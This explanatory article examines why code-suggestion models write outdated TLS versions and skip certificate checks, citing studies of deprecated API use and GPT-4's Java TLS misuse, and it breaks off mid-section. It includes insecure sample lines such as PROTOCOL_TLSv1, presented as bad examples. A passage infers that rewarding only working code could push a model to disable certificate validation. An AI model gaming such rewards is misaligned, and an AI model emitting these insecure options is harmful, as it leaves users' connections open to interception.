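# How code-suggestion models spread insecure defaults such as outdated TLS versions

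## What is an insecure default, and why do old TLS versions persist?

A code-suggestion model is a language model that writes code for a developer. Such models learn from public code, much of it old, and they sometimes write an option that was normal when that code was new and is unsafe today. The following line of Python, which prepares an encrypted network connection, is an example:

```python
context = ssl.SSLContext(ssl.PROTOCOL_TLSv1)
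```

The line is valid Python and causes at most a deprecation warning. The constant at the end restricts the connection to version 1.0 of TLS (Transport Layer Security, the protocol that encrypts and authenticates network connections). TLS 1.0 dates from 1999, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, withdrew it in 2021. A less visible fault is that, according to the Python documentation's *ssl* page, a client with this constant doesn't check that a trusted authority issued the server's certificate unless the developer turns on validation. This probably matters more than the version number, because anyone who can intercept the connection can then pose as the server without breaking any cryptography.

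An insecure default is an unsafe option that enters a program without anyone choosing it. It can be a library default, which is the value a programming library uses when the developer sets none, or a model default, which is the option a model writes when the request does not mention security.

When maintainers fix an insecure library default, the fix doesn't reach programs that set the option themselves. Until version 3.5, Python's function for fetching a server's certificate used SSL 3, the direct predecessor of TLS 1.0, unless the caller specified another version. The maintainers then made the function negotiate a version with the server, which fixed every program that had left the version out once it was upgraded to the new Python. Programs that specified SSL 3 in the call kept using it. When a model writes an old version into a call, it looks like the developer's decision and likewise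 stays in place after the library default improves.

### TLS versions and their withdrawal

TLS prevents anyone between a client and a server, such as the operator of a public wireless network, from reading the traffic or secretly altering it. It also lets the client confirm that it has reached the right server. To do this, the client must validate the server's certificate and verify the hostname, which means checking that the certificate belongs to the server the program meant to reach.

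Every connection begins with a handshake. The client sends a message called a ClientHello listing the versions it supports, and the server replies with its choice, normally the highest version that both support. Six versions have been in public use.

| Version | Published | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SSL 2 | 1995 | Prohibited 2011 |
| SSL 3 | 1996 | Prohibited June 2015 |
| TLS 1.0 | 1999 | Prohibited March 2021 |
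| TLS 1.1 | 2006 | Prohibited March 2021 |
| TLS 1.2 | 2008 | In use |
| TLS 1.3 | 2018 | In use, recommended |

SSL 3 is completely broken. In the POODLE attack of 2014, an attacker who could make a browser fall back to SSL 3 exploited the protocol's message padding to recover secrets such as login cookies, one byte at a time. Barnes, Thomson and colleagues (2015) added in *Deprecating Secure Sockets Layer Version 3.0* (the IETF's RFC 7568) that nobody could repair the protocol, because the fixes for several of its flaws depend on extensions, which were introduced with TLS.

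The case against TLS 1.0 and 1.1 is less dramatic. TLS 1.0 starts encrypting each record from the last encrypted block of the previous one, and the BEAST attack of 2011 used that predictability to test guesses about a victim's cookies. TLS 1.1 fixed this by using a fresh starting value for every record. *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (Moriarty and Farrell, 2021), also known as RFC 8996, withdrew both versions, mainly because both rely on SHA-1, an aging hash function, to protect the handshake and authenticate the server. An attacker able to perform 2<sup>77</sup> operations could tamper with the handshake and force a weaker connection. That is an enormous amount of work, but it is well below the security margin cryptographers now ask for. Neither version lets the two sides agree on a stronger hash or use modern ciphers that encrypt and authenticate data in one step.

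Moriarty and Farrell acknowledge that mitigations exist for the known attacks. They worry partly that once newer libraries drop the old protocols, nobody may be left to fix the next flaw in the older libraries that still contain them. A TLS 1.0 connection in 2026 still keeps out a casual eavesdropper, but it lacks a safety margin, and nobody is committed to maintaining the protocol.

### Pins, floors and unset versions

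Code can end up using an old TLS version in several ways, which behave very differently on the network. A version pin allows only one protocol version. A version floor is the oldest version a program will accept. The table shows the cases in Python, assuming the installed software still includes the old protocols.

| Case | Code | On the wire |
|---|---|---|
| Old version pinned | `ctx = ssl.SSLContext(ssl.PROTOCOL_TLSv1)` | The client offers TLS 1.0 alone. A modern server refuses; an old one accepts. |
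| Floor too low | `ctx = ssl.create_default_context(); ctx.minimum_version = ssl.TLSVersion.TLSv1` | The client offers TLS 1.0 to 1.3. A modern server picks 1.3; an old one may pick 1.0. |
| No version set | `ctx = ssl.SSLContext()` | The range depends on the Python version: it starts at TLS 1.2 from Python 3.10 on, and lower before that. |
| Safe call | `ctx = ssl.create_default_context(); ctx.minimum_version = ssl.TLSVersion.TLSv1_2` | The client offers TLS 1.2 and 1.3. A server limited to older versions gets no connection. |

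Under Moriarty and Farrell's rules, a server that receives a TLS 1.0 ClientHello must respond with a "protocol_version" alert and close the connection. A developer who tries a client pinned to TLS 1.0 against a current public website therefore sees it fail within seconds. The pin can survive when the other end is also old, or when both ends come from the same source. If a client and a server both use `PROTOCOL_TLSv1`, they can connect, so a test that runs them together passes.

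A low minimum version causes no failures. The client connects to modern servers over TLS 1.3, so nobody has a reason to look at the setting. Similarly, a server can negotiate TLS 1.3 in every handshake anyone observes while its configuration file still permits TLS 1.0. *Operationalising Post-Quantum TLS* (2026), a study of how organizations configure encryption, examines configuration files for this reason. A low minimum creates less exposure than pinning the connection to an old version, because the connection drops to TLS 1.0 only if the other side supports nothing newer or an attacker interferes with the handshake.

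Advice about code that sets no TLS version can go out of date. CodeQL's *Default version of SSL/TLS may be insecure*, part of the documentation for GitHub's code-scanning tool, warns that Python's default allows TLS 1.0 and 1.1. That was true for years, but according to the Python documentation, a call that sets no version has required at least TLS 1.2 since Python 3.10. The call still skips certificate validation, which a developer who checks only the version would miss.

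`create_default_context()` turns on certificate validation and hostname verification for clients. Python's maintainers may tighten its settings at any time without a deprecation period, and programs that rely on it inherit those improvements. Setting `minimum_version` explicitly, as CodeQL's *Use of insecure SSL/TLS version* recommends, protects programs that may run on older Python versions. A small drawback is that if the library later raises its default minimum to TLS 1.3, the explicit setting will keep the program's minimum at 1.2.

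### Names that mislead

The option names are misleading. In Python, `PROTOCOL_SSLv23` is an alias for `PROTOCOL_TLS` and selects the highest version that both sides support, although its name suggests SSL 2 or 3. The older edition of the Python documentation's *ssl* page lists it as the library default in Python 2, which helps explain why it appears so often in old code. The similarly named `PROTOCOL_SSLv3` restricts the connection to SSL 3, the protocol that POODLE broke.

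`PROTOCOL_TLSv1_2` looks modern, but it pins connections to TLS 1.2 and so rules out TLS 1.3. CodeQL offers it as a replacement for the older constants, although Python's maintainers deprecated every version-specific constant in Python 3.6. A pin to TLS 1.2 is safe by the IETF's rules today, but it will become outdated as pins to earlier versions did. The client-testing service How's My SSL? already rates TLS 1.2 connections "Improvable" and will rate them "Bad" from December 14, 2026, according to its *TLS 1.3, 1.2, and post-quantum ranking changes* (2026). Its standard is much stricter than the IETF's, since it will also give a "Bad" rating to TLS 1.3 connections without protection against quantum computers.

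Java has a similar problem. Its standard TLS library, JSSE (Java Secure Socket Extension), accepts `SSLContext.getInstance("SSL")`, and in the usual implementation `"SSL"` is another name for `"TLS"`, which leaves the choice of version to the platform. `getInstance("TLSv1")` looks more up to date but specifies TLS 1.0. PVS-Studio's *V5313. OWASP. Do not use old versions of SSL/TLS protocols* (2025), from the maker of another code checker, flags `"TLSv1"` and suggests `"TLSv1.2"` instead, but notes that plain `"TLS"` is usually the best value.

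### When the runtime overrides the source

Even a reader who knows all these names cannot tell from the source code alone which TLS version a program will use, because Python uses a separate encryption library, OpenSSL, for TLS. Whoever builds OpenSSL can leave out old protocols, and TLS 1.3 is available only with OpenSSL 1.1.1 or later.

Between 2021 and 2024, the common platforms disabled TLS 1.0 and 1.1 by default. Oracle's April 2021 Java updates did so through a security settings file, so a Java client that requests TLS 1.0 normally throws an exception before it sends anything. OpenSSL 3.0, released in September 2021, still contains both versions but allows them only if someone lowers its security level to zero. Python 3.10, released in October 2021, set a minimum of TLS 1.2 for negotiated connections. Go made TLS 1.2 the default minimum for clients in version 1.18 (March 2022) and for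 servers in version 1.22 (February 2024).

On a current installation, the Python line with `PROTOCOL_TLSv1` often fails on the developer's own machine, whatever the server supports, and setting a low minimum version often has no effect. On an old server image or an appliance that nobody has upgraded, the same code can still produce a TLS 1.0 connection. Counting old version names in source code measures what people and models write, not how many connections use those versions. A developer can check which version a Python program and its server agreed on by calling `version()` on the open connection.

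### How many servers still accept TLS 1.0 or 1.1

Estimates of how many servers still support old TLS versions vary widely, depending on which machines researchers count and whether they test what a server accepts or what it prefers. Kopriva (2024), in *Changes in SSL and TLS support in 2024*, used data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and found that around 22% of addresses answering on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, supported TLS 1.0 and 1.1. The share barely changed during the year. The data covered between 124 and 166 million addresses, so 22% is roughly 30 million. Many of these are not ordinary websites; some are only the settings page of a home router. Fewer than half of the addresses supported TLS 1.2, so among machines that use TLS at all, the share accepting the old versions is probably well above 22%.

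By contrast, *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026), which reports a crawl that reached 819,002 of the million most popular websites, lists just 106 sites under TLS 1.0 and none under TLS 1.1. It lists one version per site, apparently the one that the server and a modern crawler agreed on, so a site that prefers TLS 1.3 but still accepts TLS 1.0 is not counted as old. The two results are compatible because old versions remain widely available but up-to-date clients almost never use them. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring group, made much the same point in 2021, when it noted that most browsers would not use the old versions unless someone configured them to.

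A client that a developer writes lacks the browser's protection, so its own minimum TLS version determines what happens when it connects to an old server. Setting that minimum at TLS 1.3 would be premature for many purposes. In *Mind the Gap*, Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a million domains with a client that offered only TLS 1.3, and 74,585 of them rejected it over the protocol version or a related policy. TLS 1.2 remains the practical minimum for a program that has to connect to arbitrary servers.

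### Why old code survives

Some old settings are deliberate. Moriarty and Farrell acknowledge that systems without TLS 1.2 may remain in operation, and that anyone who follows the new rules will be unable to connect to them. A developer who must reach such a system has to lower the minimum TLS version, and that setting can easily stay in the code after the system is retired.

Other settings come from examples. In *Example suggest to use a TLSv1 socket*, a report to Python's bug tracker, Roeckx pointed out that the official documentation used `PROTOCOL_TLSv1` in sample code. The pages, for Python 2 and Python 3, were the first examples Roeckx had found through Google on how to make such a connection. The maintainers corrected them, but the replacement in the entry on hostname verification still uses `PROTOCOL_TLSv1_2`, which the same page lists as deprecated. The corrections also did not change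 the copies that readers had already made.

*Operationalising Post-Quantum TLS* examined 5,982 TLS setups for the web server nginx, collected from GitHub, and found that 21.8% permitted TLS 1.0 or 1.1. About 43% of the setups had placeholder addresses such as `localhost` or `example.com`, which suggests templates, tutorials and test systems. The sample is therefore weak evidence about live servers, but better evidence about the text that people copy. Old-style shorthand for choosing ciphers, a separate setting from the protocol version, appeared in 47.3% of setups from archived projects and 30.8% of those from active ones. Maintainers do clean up old settings, but abandoned files stay online.

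Much old code also survives because it works. Censys' *FTP Exposure Brief* (2026), a survey of servers for the file-transfer protocol FTP, counted 115,268 services that still negotiated TLS 1.0 or 1.1, about 3.3% of those where Censys saw a TLS connection. Roughly 71% were in Japan, concentrated among a few hosting and network operators. Censys attributes the general state of FTP servers to hosting-platform defaults that probably nobody revisited. The numbers can fall quickly where people retire old systems. Kopriva's *Positive trends related to public IP ranges from the year 2025* (2025) reported that the number of web servers supporting SSL 3 fell from almost two million to a little over one million within a year.

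### Completion, chat and agents

Code-suggestion models reach developers through tools that differ in how much a person sees. A completion tool proposes the next few words or lines as the developer types in the editor, and one keystroke accepts them. With a chat tool, the developer describes a problem, gets back an explanation with a block of code, and pastes the code into the program. An agent receives a task, reads and edits the project's files, and runs commands and tests until the result seems to work, so the developer may first see the code as a finished change across many files. An agent that runs its code against a modern server is likely to notice a pin to TLS 1.0, because the connection fails. But a minimum version set too low produces no error for either an agent or a person to notice.

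## How does a model come to write the old option?

Completion tools, chat tools and agents all produce code in the same basic way. A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the line or file is finished.

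A model writes the TLS version as a few tokens within a constant's name. Suppose the text so far is `context = ssl.SSLContext(ssl.PROTOCOL_TLSv1`. If the next token is a closing parenthesis, the program gets TLS 1.0, which has been withdrawn, but if it is `_2`, the program gets TLS 1.2, which is still current. Models split such names in different places, so the choice may not always depend on a single token.

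### What training rewards

In the main phase of training, the model receives huge amounts of real text and code and predicts each token from the ones before it. Every prediction has a cost, called the loss:

```text
loss = −log P(actual next token | preceding tokens)
```

The loss is small when the model gave the actual token a high probability. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss. Suppose real programs continue a certain piece of code with an old option one time in five. The average loss at that point is lowest when the model gives the old option a probability of 20%. If the model gave it a probability near zero, the loss would be large one time in five, and training would push the probability back up.

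Nothing in this formula marks an option as withdrawn. The IETF's notice withdrawing TLS 1.0 is probably in the training data of most models, but only as more text to predict. Training on it makes a model better at continuing a discussion of TLS versions, which is different from changing the constant it writes in a line of Python, and a model can explain that TLS 1.0 is obsolete and still write it. The formula also doesn't account for age, so a file from 2012 counts as much as one from 2025 unless the model's developer filters or reweights the data. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) point out in *LibEvoBench*, a test of how well models handle changing libraries, that training merges code for many library versions into one set of parameters, with no explicit mechanism for keeping the versions apart.

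The last step, called decoding, turns probabilities into text. A greedy decoder always takes the most likely token. A sampling decoder draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it occasionally picks unlikely options. Many tools sample at a "temperature" below 1, which falls between the two by making likely tokens even more likely. None of these methods selects for security. *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, an early study of GitHub's assistant Copilot, likewise noted that the tool generated the completion that best matched the preceding code, which is not necessarily the best code by any measure, including security.

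### How the surrounding code shifts the odds

The model's probability of writing the old option depends on the text before the gap as well as on how often the option appears across all public code. An example with invented numbers shows how much that text can matter.

Suppose that in code as a whole, the old and the new option stand at odds of 1 to 4, so the old one has a probability of 20%. The developer is working in a file that looks old, with Python 2 print statements and a library nobody has updated for years. Suppose such a file is ten times as likely to accompany the old option as the new one. By Bayes' rule, the odds are multiplied by ten:

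```text
(1 : 4) × (10 : 1) = 10 : 4
10 / (10 + 4) ≈ 71%
```

The next table gives the share of completions that would contain the old option under different decoders. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds.

| Setting (invented numbers) | Greedy | Sampling | Sampling at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clue to the file's age | 0% | 20% | 6% |
| Legacy-looking file | 100% | 71% | 86% |

Although four-fifths of all code in the example uses the new option, a greedy decoder always writes the old one in the legacy-looking file. It never does so in a neutral file, so the same model could look safe in a test that starts from an empty file but unsafe when used to maintain an old program. Sampling can produce the old option even when it is the less likely choice. If each completion has a 20% chance of containing it, the chance that at least one of five does is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about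 67%.

### Probabilities from a real completer

Probabilities for TLS options are scarce because commercial tools rarely show them. The clearest published ones come from *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020), a study of deliberate attacks on code completers. The researchers trained a completer based on GPT-2, a small language model by today's standards, on 2,800 popular Python repositories. They also recorded what the unaltered completer suggested.

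One of their test files came from Remi, a library for building web interfaces, and contained the setting `ssl_version=ssl.PROTOCOL_TLSv1_2`. The researchers had the completer fill in the name after `ssl.`, considering only names that belong to Python's `ssl` module. Its five likeliest suggestions were these:

| Suggestion | Probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `CERT_REQUIRED` | 35.9% | Requires certificate validation; not a version |
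| `PROTOCOL_SSLv23` | 28.0% | Negotiates the highest shared version |
| `CERT_NONE` | 24.6% | Turns certificate validation off; not a version |
| `PROTOCOL_SSLv3` | 6.0% | Allows SSL 3 alone |
| `SSLContext` | 3.1% | A class; not a version |

The five suggestions don't include TLS 1.2, the developer's actual choice. Their probabilities add up to 97.6%, so at most 2.4% was left for it. The completer had evidently learned which names often follow `ssl.`, but only roughly which ones fit this setting. Among the real protocol versions, `PROTOCOL_SSLv23` ranked first, and Schuster and colleagues confirmed that it was also the most common choice in a collection of GitHub code.

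In four other files that set a TLS version, SSL 3 had an average probability of 12.4%. It was not the top suggestion in any of the five files, so a greedy decoder would never have written it. A sampling decoder would have written it about one time in eight in those four, and a completion menu of five suggestions would often have shown it. Five files are a tiny sample, and a current model would be unlikely to offer a certificate setting where a protocol version belongs. The figures show that an unsafe option can have a noticeable probability without any attacker, but not how often today's models write SSL 3.

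The study also suggests that context matters, though this evidence comes from encryption modes rather than TLS. When a file set the mode twice, the completer's second suggestion depended heavily on the developer's first choice and generally repeated it. If TLS settings behave the same way, an old constant near the top of a file makes another one further down more likely.

### Deprecated functions in 28,125 prompts

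Larger-scale measurements are available only outside TLS. In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied deprecated functions in eight Python libraries, most of them for scientific computing and machine learning. Few of these functions have anything to do with security, but the situation is similar because the model can write either a familiar old name or its recommended replacement.

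The researchers first collected 145 pairs of old and new functions from documentation and change logs. They then searched public repositories for code that called either member of a pair, and found 9,022 pieces of outdated code and 19,103 pieces of current code. They cut each piece off just before the call and gave the preceding lines to seven models, which made 28,125 prompts. Each model wrote one completion per prompt with greedy decoding. The main measure was the deprecated usage rate:

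```text
                             completions with the old function
deprecated usage rate = ───────────────────────────────────────────
                        completions with the old or new function
```

| Model | After outdated code | After current code | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 77.7% | 9.0% | 24.9% |
| CodeGen 2B | 89.6% | 11.3% | 32.6% |
| CodeGen 6B | 90.0% | 11.1% | 34.2% |
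| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 69.7% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 79.4% | 17.0% | 34.4% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 86.9% | 12.1% | 34.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.7% | 17.8% | 37.4% |

The models wrote the old function in 70–90% of the counted cases when the preceding code was outdated, and in 9–18% when it was current. This contrast is larger than the one in the invented example. For CodeLlama, the odds of the old function were about 6.6 to 1 after outdated code and 1 to 7 after current code, a nearly fiftyfold difference. Greedy decoding exaggerates the effect because it turns a slight preference into a certain choice.

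Wang, Huang and colleagues therefore also examined token probabilities in the six open models, where these were available. They added up the log probabilities of the tokens in the old function's name when it followed a given prompt, then did the same for the new name. All six models gave the old name a significantly higher likelihood after outdated code, while the new name was more likely after current code. The preference is therefore present in the models' probabilities before a decoder selects any tokens.

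These rates count only the completions in which a model called one of the two functions, which were 9–23% of the total. The rest called neither, often because another function could plausibly come next. For GPT-3.5 the share was 13.2%, so old functions appeared in about 5% of all its completions. Later papers tend to miss this distinction. For example, *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) cites the 37.4% as a share of all the API calls that GPT-3.5 generated.

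It is also unclear what in the old code leads a model to write the old option. The outdated and current prompts came from different functions, with few variable and call names in common, so they may have differed in purpose as well as age. Some of the files were probably also in the models' training data, in which case a model may have reproduced the original line. A cleaner experiment would make the same prompt look older or newer while keeping the task fixed.

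The differences between libraries are perhaps the most useful result for TLS. The models chose the old function in roughly 50–70% of the cases that counted for PyTorch, a machine-learning library, but in less than 20% for NumPy, a numerical library. PyTorch's maintainers had moved many functions to a new location without changing how programmers use them, so that `torch.lstsq` became `torch.linalg.lstsq`. Wang, Huang and colleagues suggest that such pairs are hard to tell apart because the code around them looks the same. This pattern holds only loosely across the eight libraries. `PROTOCOL_TLSv1` and `PROTOCOL_TLSv1_2` are an extreme case, because one can replace the other without any other change to the program. If this explanation is right, the surrounding code often gives a model little help in choosing between them, so the model picks the more common one.

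### What has changed in newer models

Those seven models date from early 2024 or earlier. The newest systematic test, by Cipollone and colleagues, includes thirteen models up to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. It covers 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, and compares functions that stayed the same across versions with functions that maintainers added, changed or removed.

The accuracy gap between stable and changing functions has narrowed a great deal. Given a description of the function needed, GPT-4.1 correctly filled in PyTorch calls in real code for 75.8% of stable functions and 61.3% of changing ones. GPT-5.5 reached 90.4% and 89.0%. Averaged over all tasks and libraries, GPT-5.5 still scored about six points lower on changing functions, with the largest losses on the most recent library versions.

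Function names from the wrong era have become rare. In tests of name selection, they made up at most 1.2% of the answers from each OpenAI, Google and Anthropic model. Wrong-era parameters were more common. When GPT-5.5 had to list all of a function's parameters from memory, 4–6% of those it gave belonged to another version. In ordinary calls, which include only the parameters a program needs, about 2% did.

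This is real progress, but its relevance to TLS is limited because the benchmark counts a name as belonging to the wrong era only if the library version in question doesn't offer it. `PROTOCOL_TLSv1` is deprecated but still part of Python, so it would count as valid. Cipollone and colleagues observed that models without version-specific knowledge tend to produce very common names that work in most versions. Such code runs and passes static checks, so nothing prompts an agent with access to the documentation to look it up.

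In the benchmark, naming the library version in the prompt made no measurable difference to accuracy, whereas describing the required function raised it by 10–20 points. The models worked without tools and mostly without extended reasoning. In a smaller test with reasoning switched on, scores rose, but the gap in scores between stable and changing functions still widened for more recent versions.

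Liu and colleagues found that small open models still write deprecated calls fairly readily. They took contexts from code that used the current function, sampled five completions for each, and kept the contexts in which at least one completion contained the old function. With three models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters, they collected more than 7,000 such cases. In one case, the program had to check whether an object was close to its goal. One completion used the deprecated `torch.norm`, one used its replacement `torch.linalg.norm`, and three solved the problem with other functions. Because the researchers kept only the contexts where the old function appeared, the number of cases doesn't measure how often models write it. The cases do show that a tool that samples completions can produce an old call even when the surrounding code is current.

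### Advice that ages, and advice that was already old

A model's training data ends at a cutoff date, and its parameters contain nothing published later, so its advice grows more outdated after that date. TLS 1.2 will eventually be deprecated, as TLS 1.0 was, and a model with a cutoff before that decision will keep recommending it unless someone supplies newer information.

Describing a library change in the prompt helps a model use the new interface, but not reliably. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, most of them older ones such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini, on 270 changes made to Python libraries after the models' training cutoffs. When the prompt contained a short note about the change, about 75% of the generated programs made at least some use of the new interface, and 42.55% of those programs ran. With full documentation, 66.36% ran. When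 programs failed to adopt a change, they used an old function in 16.4% of cases and left out the required function in 42.1%.

The cutoff can't explain why a current model would write TLS 1.0, however, because the models in use in 2026 have cutoffs years after that version was withdrawn. The remaining explanation is the amount of older text in their training data.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, found that models also tend to choose old versions of software libraries. They gave ten recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and asked them to write a version number next to each library they used. Depending on the model, the median version was 9 to 31 months older than the training cutoff. Qwen3.5-397B had the latest cutoff and the largest lag. Its self-reported cutoff was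 January 2026, but half of the versions it named dated from June 2023 or earlier.

The models also tended to choose the same versions. Of the version numbers that the ten models attached to `requests`, a popular library for web connections, 75% were 2.31.0, although the library has had more than fifty releases. Many of the versions had security flaws, and for each model 72–91% of these flaws were public before its cutoff. The flaw counts include some versions that the researchers filled in where a model gave none, so the lag is the cleaner result. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* attributes the pattern to older releases having had years to accumulate tutorials, answers and configuration files, while recent ones have had little time. This is an inference, since the researchers couldn't inspect the training data, but it fits the results better than the idea that the models don't know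 about new releases. TLS 1.0 had 22 years to accumulate such text before it was withdrawn.

### Steps that examples leave out

So far the old and the new option have competed for the same place in a line. Often the safe version needs an additional step, and then the model must produce lines that most examples don't contain. Java's plain TLS sockets are a good example. They validate the server's certificate but don't verify the hostname unless the program asks for it:

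```java
SSLParameters params = socket.getSSLParameters();
params.setEndpointIdentificationAlgorithm("HTTPS");
socket.setSSLParameters(params);
```

The code in a socket tutorial can work without these lines. Suppose only one example in ten includes them. A greedy decoder will then always skip them and go on to sending data, and the resulting code won't look old or wrong. *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (2026) reports tests in which every valid Java program that Llama 3.3 wrote for TLS sockets or hostname verification contained some API misuse. This is consistent with missing steps, though other mistakes can also count as misuse.

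Security fixes tend to make code longer, because most add something such as a check or an error handler. The training method described in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) therefore penalizes a model for deleting too much code but tolerates moderate growth. Library designers can avoid the extra length by putting the safe steps into one short call. Python's `create_default_context()` does this, and where public examples use it, the common version is also the safe one.

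### Rewards for code that works

After learning to predict tokens, most current models go through further training. In one common form, reinforcement learning, the model writes many programs, an automatic system tests them, and training makes the model more likely to write code like the programs that passed. This changes the objective from resembling existing code to producing code that works. It should reduce invented function names and calls that no longer exist, which may partly explain why newer models do much better with libraries that change over time.

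Whether it helps with insecure options depends entirely on the tests. *SecureCodeRL* (2026), a small pilot project, makes the issue explicit by splitting the reward in two:

```text
R = α · R_func + β · R_sec
```

The first term of the reward measures whether the program works, and the second comes from Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for security problems. Without the second term, two programs that pass the same tests earn the same reward, even if one accepts TLS 1.0.

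If a model is rewarded only for working code, tests against a modern server would discourage code that allows only TLS 1.0, but not code that sets a low minimum version. The reward may even favor code that disables certificate validation, because test servers often use certificates that no trusted authority has issued. A client that skips validation connects to these servers at once, while a correct client fails until someone configures it to trust the certificate. This is an inference from how the protocol works. No published measurement shows how often it happens in training, and the companies behind the leading models disclose little about their tests or how much weight they give to security.

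### What researchers can and cannot inspect

Researchers have shown that models still give old options some probability and that the surrounding code changes it. They can measure this by reading the probabilities of open models or by counting the completions of any model. The evidence is weaker that an option's probability depends on how often it appears in the training data. This is mostly an inference, because the makers of most models don't publish their training data.

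Wang, Huang and colleagues used public repositories as a stand-in for training data. Of the examples they found there, 32% called the old function, and the models' overall deprecated usage rates ranged from 25% to 38%. This similarity proves little, because the researchers drew their prompts from the same examples in the same proportion, and any model that follows its context would end up near that figure. Misuse rates in GPT-4's output and in GitHub code are also similar, which is consistent with models learning the old option from training code but doesn't trace any suggestion to its source. Other researchers assume the link. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) tested models up to GPT-5 and attributed insecure suggestions to insecure training code based on earlier studies.

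A direct test is possible for a few models. StarCoder2, for example, learned from The Stack v2, an open collection of more than three billion files that *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) examined for hidden vulnerabilities. Someone could count how often each TLS constant appears in that collection and compare the counts with the probabilities that StarCoder2 assigns to the constants. The count would have to use the edition StarCoder2 was trained on, since the collection also exists in versions without near-duplicate files. Removing duplicates reduces the weight of a tutorial file that thousands of people have copied whole, but it has much less effect on a snippet pasted into thousands of different programs.

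### Does generated code feed the next model?

Developers publish code that models have written, and later models train on public code. If the generated code contains old options, it could keep them common long after people stop choosing them. This feedback loop is plausible, but it remains a hypothesis for security options.

Some of the conditions for it exist. Old code lasts. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that programmers eventually replace only 22% of deprecated calls. Fresh human advice is also getting scarcer, at least on Stack Overflow, where new questions fell from about 183,000 a month in 2020 to at most about 18,000 a month in 2025, according to *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*.

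Laboratory experiments show that such loops can damage a model. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a critique of research methods, describes an experiment with code. The researchers trained a model on 50,000 Python samples, then trained each new model on code generated by the previous one, for ten generations. Performance declined steadily. But each generation learned only from its predecessor's output, while real training sets also contain a large stock of human code. According to the research summarized in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), a sufficient share of human data can prevent this kind of decline. These experiments measured general quality and did not track TLS versions or any other security option across generations.

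It is also unclear whether the loop would make old options more or less common. In the invented example, a greedy decoder never writes the old option in a neutral file, so its output would make that option rarer in new projects. In legacy-looking files, it would raise the option's share from 71% to 100%. Old options might thus disappear from new code while becoming entrenched in old code. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* also notes that repeated training on generated data tends to eliminate rare cases first. A newly recommended setting is rare in its early years, so the loop could slow its spread even if it never made TLS 1.0 more common. People also mostly publish generated code that works, which would again filter out failing pins but not low minimum versions.

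## How often does AI-generated code contain insecure options?

Measured failure rates for generated code range from a few percent to 100%, depending on what researchers asked for and what they counted as a failure. The main tests do not report how often models write outdated TLS versions. The closest figure is from Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, where models picked a weak cryptographic algorithm in about 13% of the tasks that tested this choice. Failure rates for TLS code are much higher, but the cause is missing identity checks, not outdated versions.

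### Tests that invite a mistake

The first large test was *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, from 2021, when Copilot was new. The researchers wrote 89 short, unfinished programs and asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each. About 40% of the 1,689 usable results were vulnerable. When the researchers counted only Copilot's top suggestion for each program, the figure was 39%. The US National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and New York University funded the work, and none of them sells code scanners.

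Most of the weaknesses came from a list of the 25 most dangerous entries in the CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), a public catalogue of kinds of software weakness. The researchers built each program so that a simple, working completion could easily contain one particular weakness. The 40% rate therefore applies to situations where a mistake is likely, and most lines of ordinary code give no opportunity for one. The count was also lenient in some ways, because the researchers looked only for the weakness each program was designed to test for, so a completion with a different flaw passed, and they gave unfinished code the benefit of the doubt.

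The study also tested how existing code affects Copilot's suggestions, using a scenario involving SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. From the standard version of the unfinished program, Copilot produced 6 vulnerable completions out of 25. When the researchers added a safe database function above the gap, none of 18 completions was vulnerable. When they added a vulnerable function instead, 17 of 18 were. This is a single scenario, but the effect matches the one for deprecated Python functions in direction and roughly in size. Models mostly wrote those functions after outdated code.

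### TLS code from GPT-4

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models*, tested TLS code directly. They looked for API misuse, meaning a call to a security library that runs but breaks the rules that make it safe. In September 2023 they gave GPT-4 three Java tasks for each of 16 security functions, 48 in total, and collected 30 answers to each task. The tasks did not mention secure coding.

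Of the 1,440 answers, 1,057 contained a valid program, and 946 of those used the library the task was meant to test. Mousavi and colleagues ran a scanner on the encryption and TLS programs, corrected its results by hand, and checked the rest manually. Roughly 70% of the 946 programs contained misuse. GPT-4's first answers were safe for all three tasks in only two of the 16 functions, hashing and random number generation.

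For JSSE, Java's standard TLS library, the misuse rate was about 85%:

| Task | Programs counted | With misuse | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a TLS socket | 76 | 76 (100%) | No hostname verification |
| Verify a hostname | 45 | 23 (51%) | Accepts any hostname |
| Validate a certificate | 27 | 27 (100%) | Mostly accepts any certificate |
| All three | 148 | 126 (85%) | |

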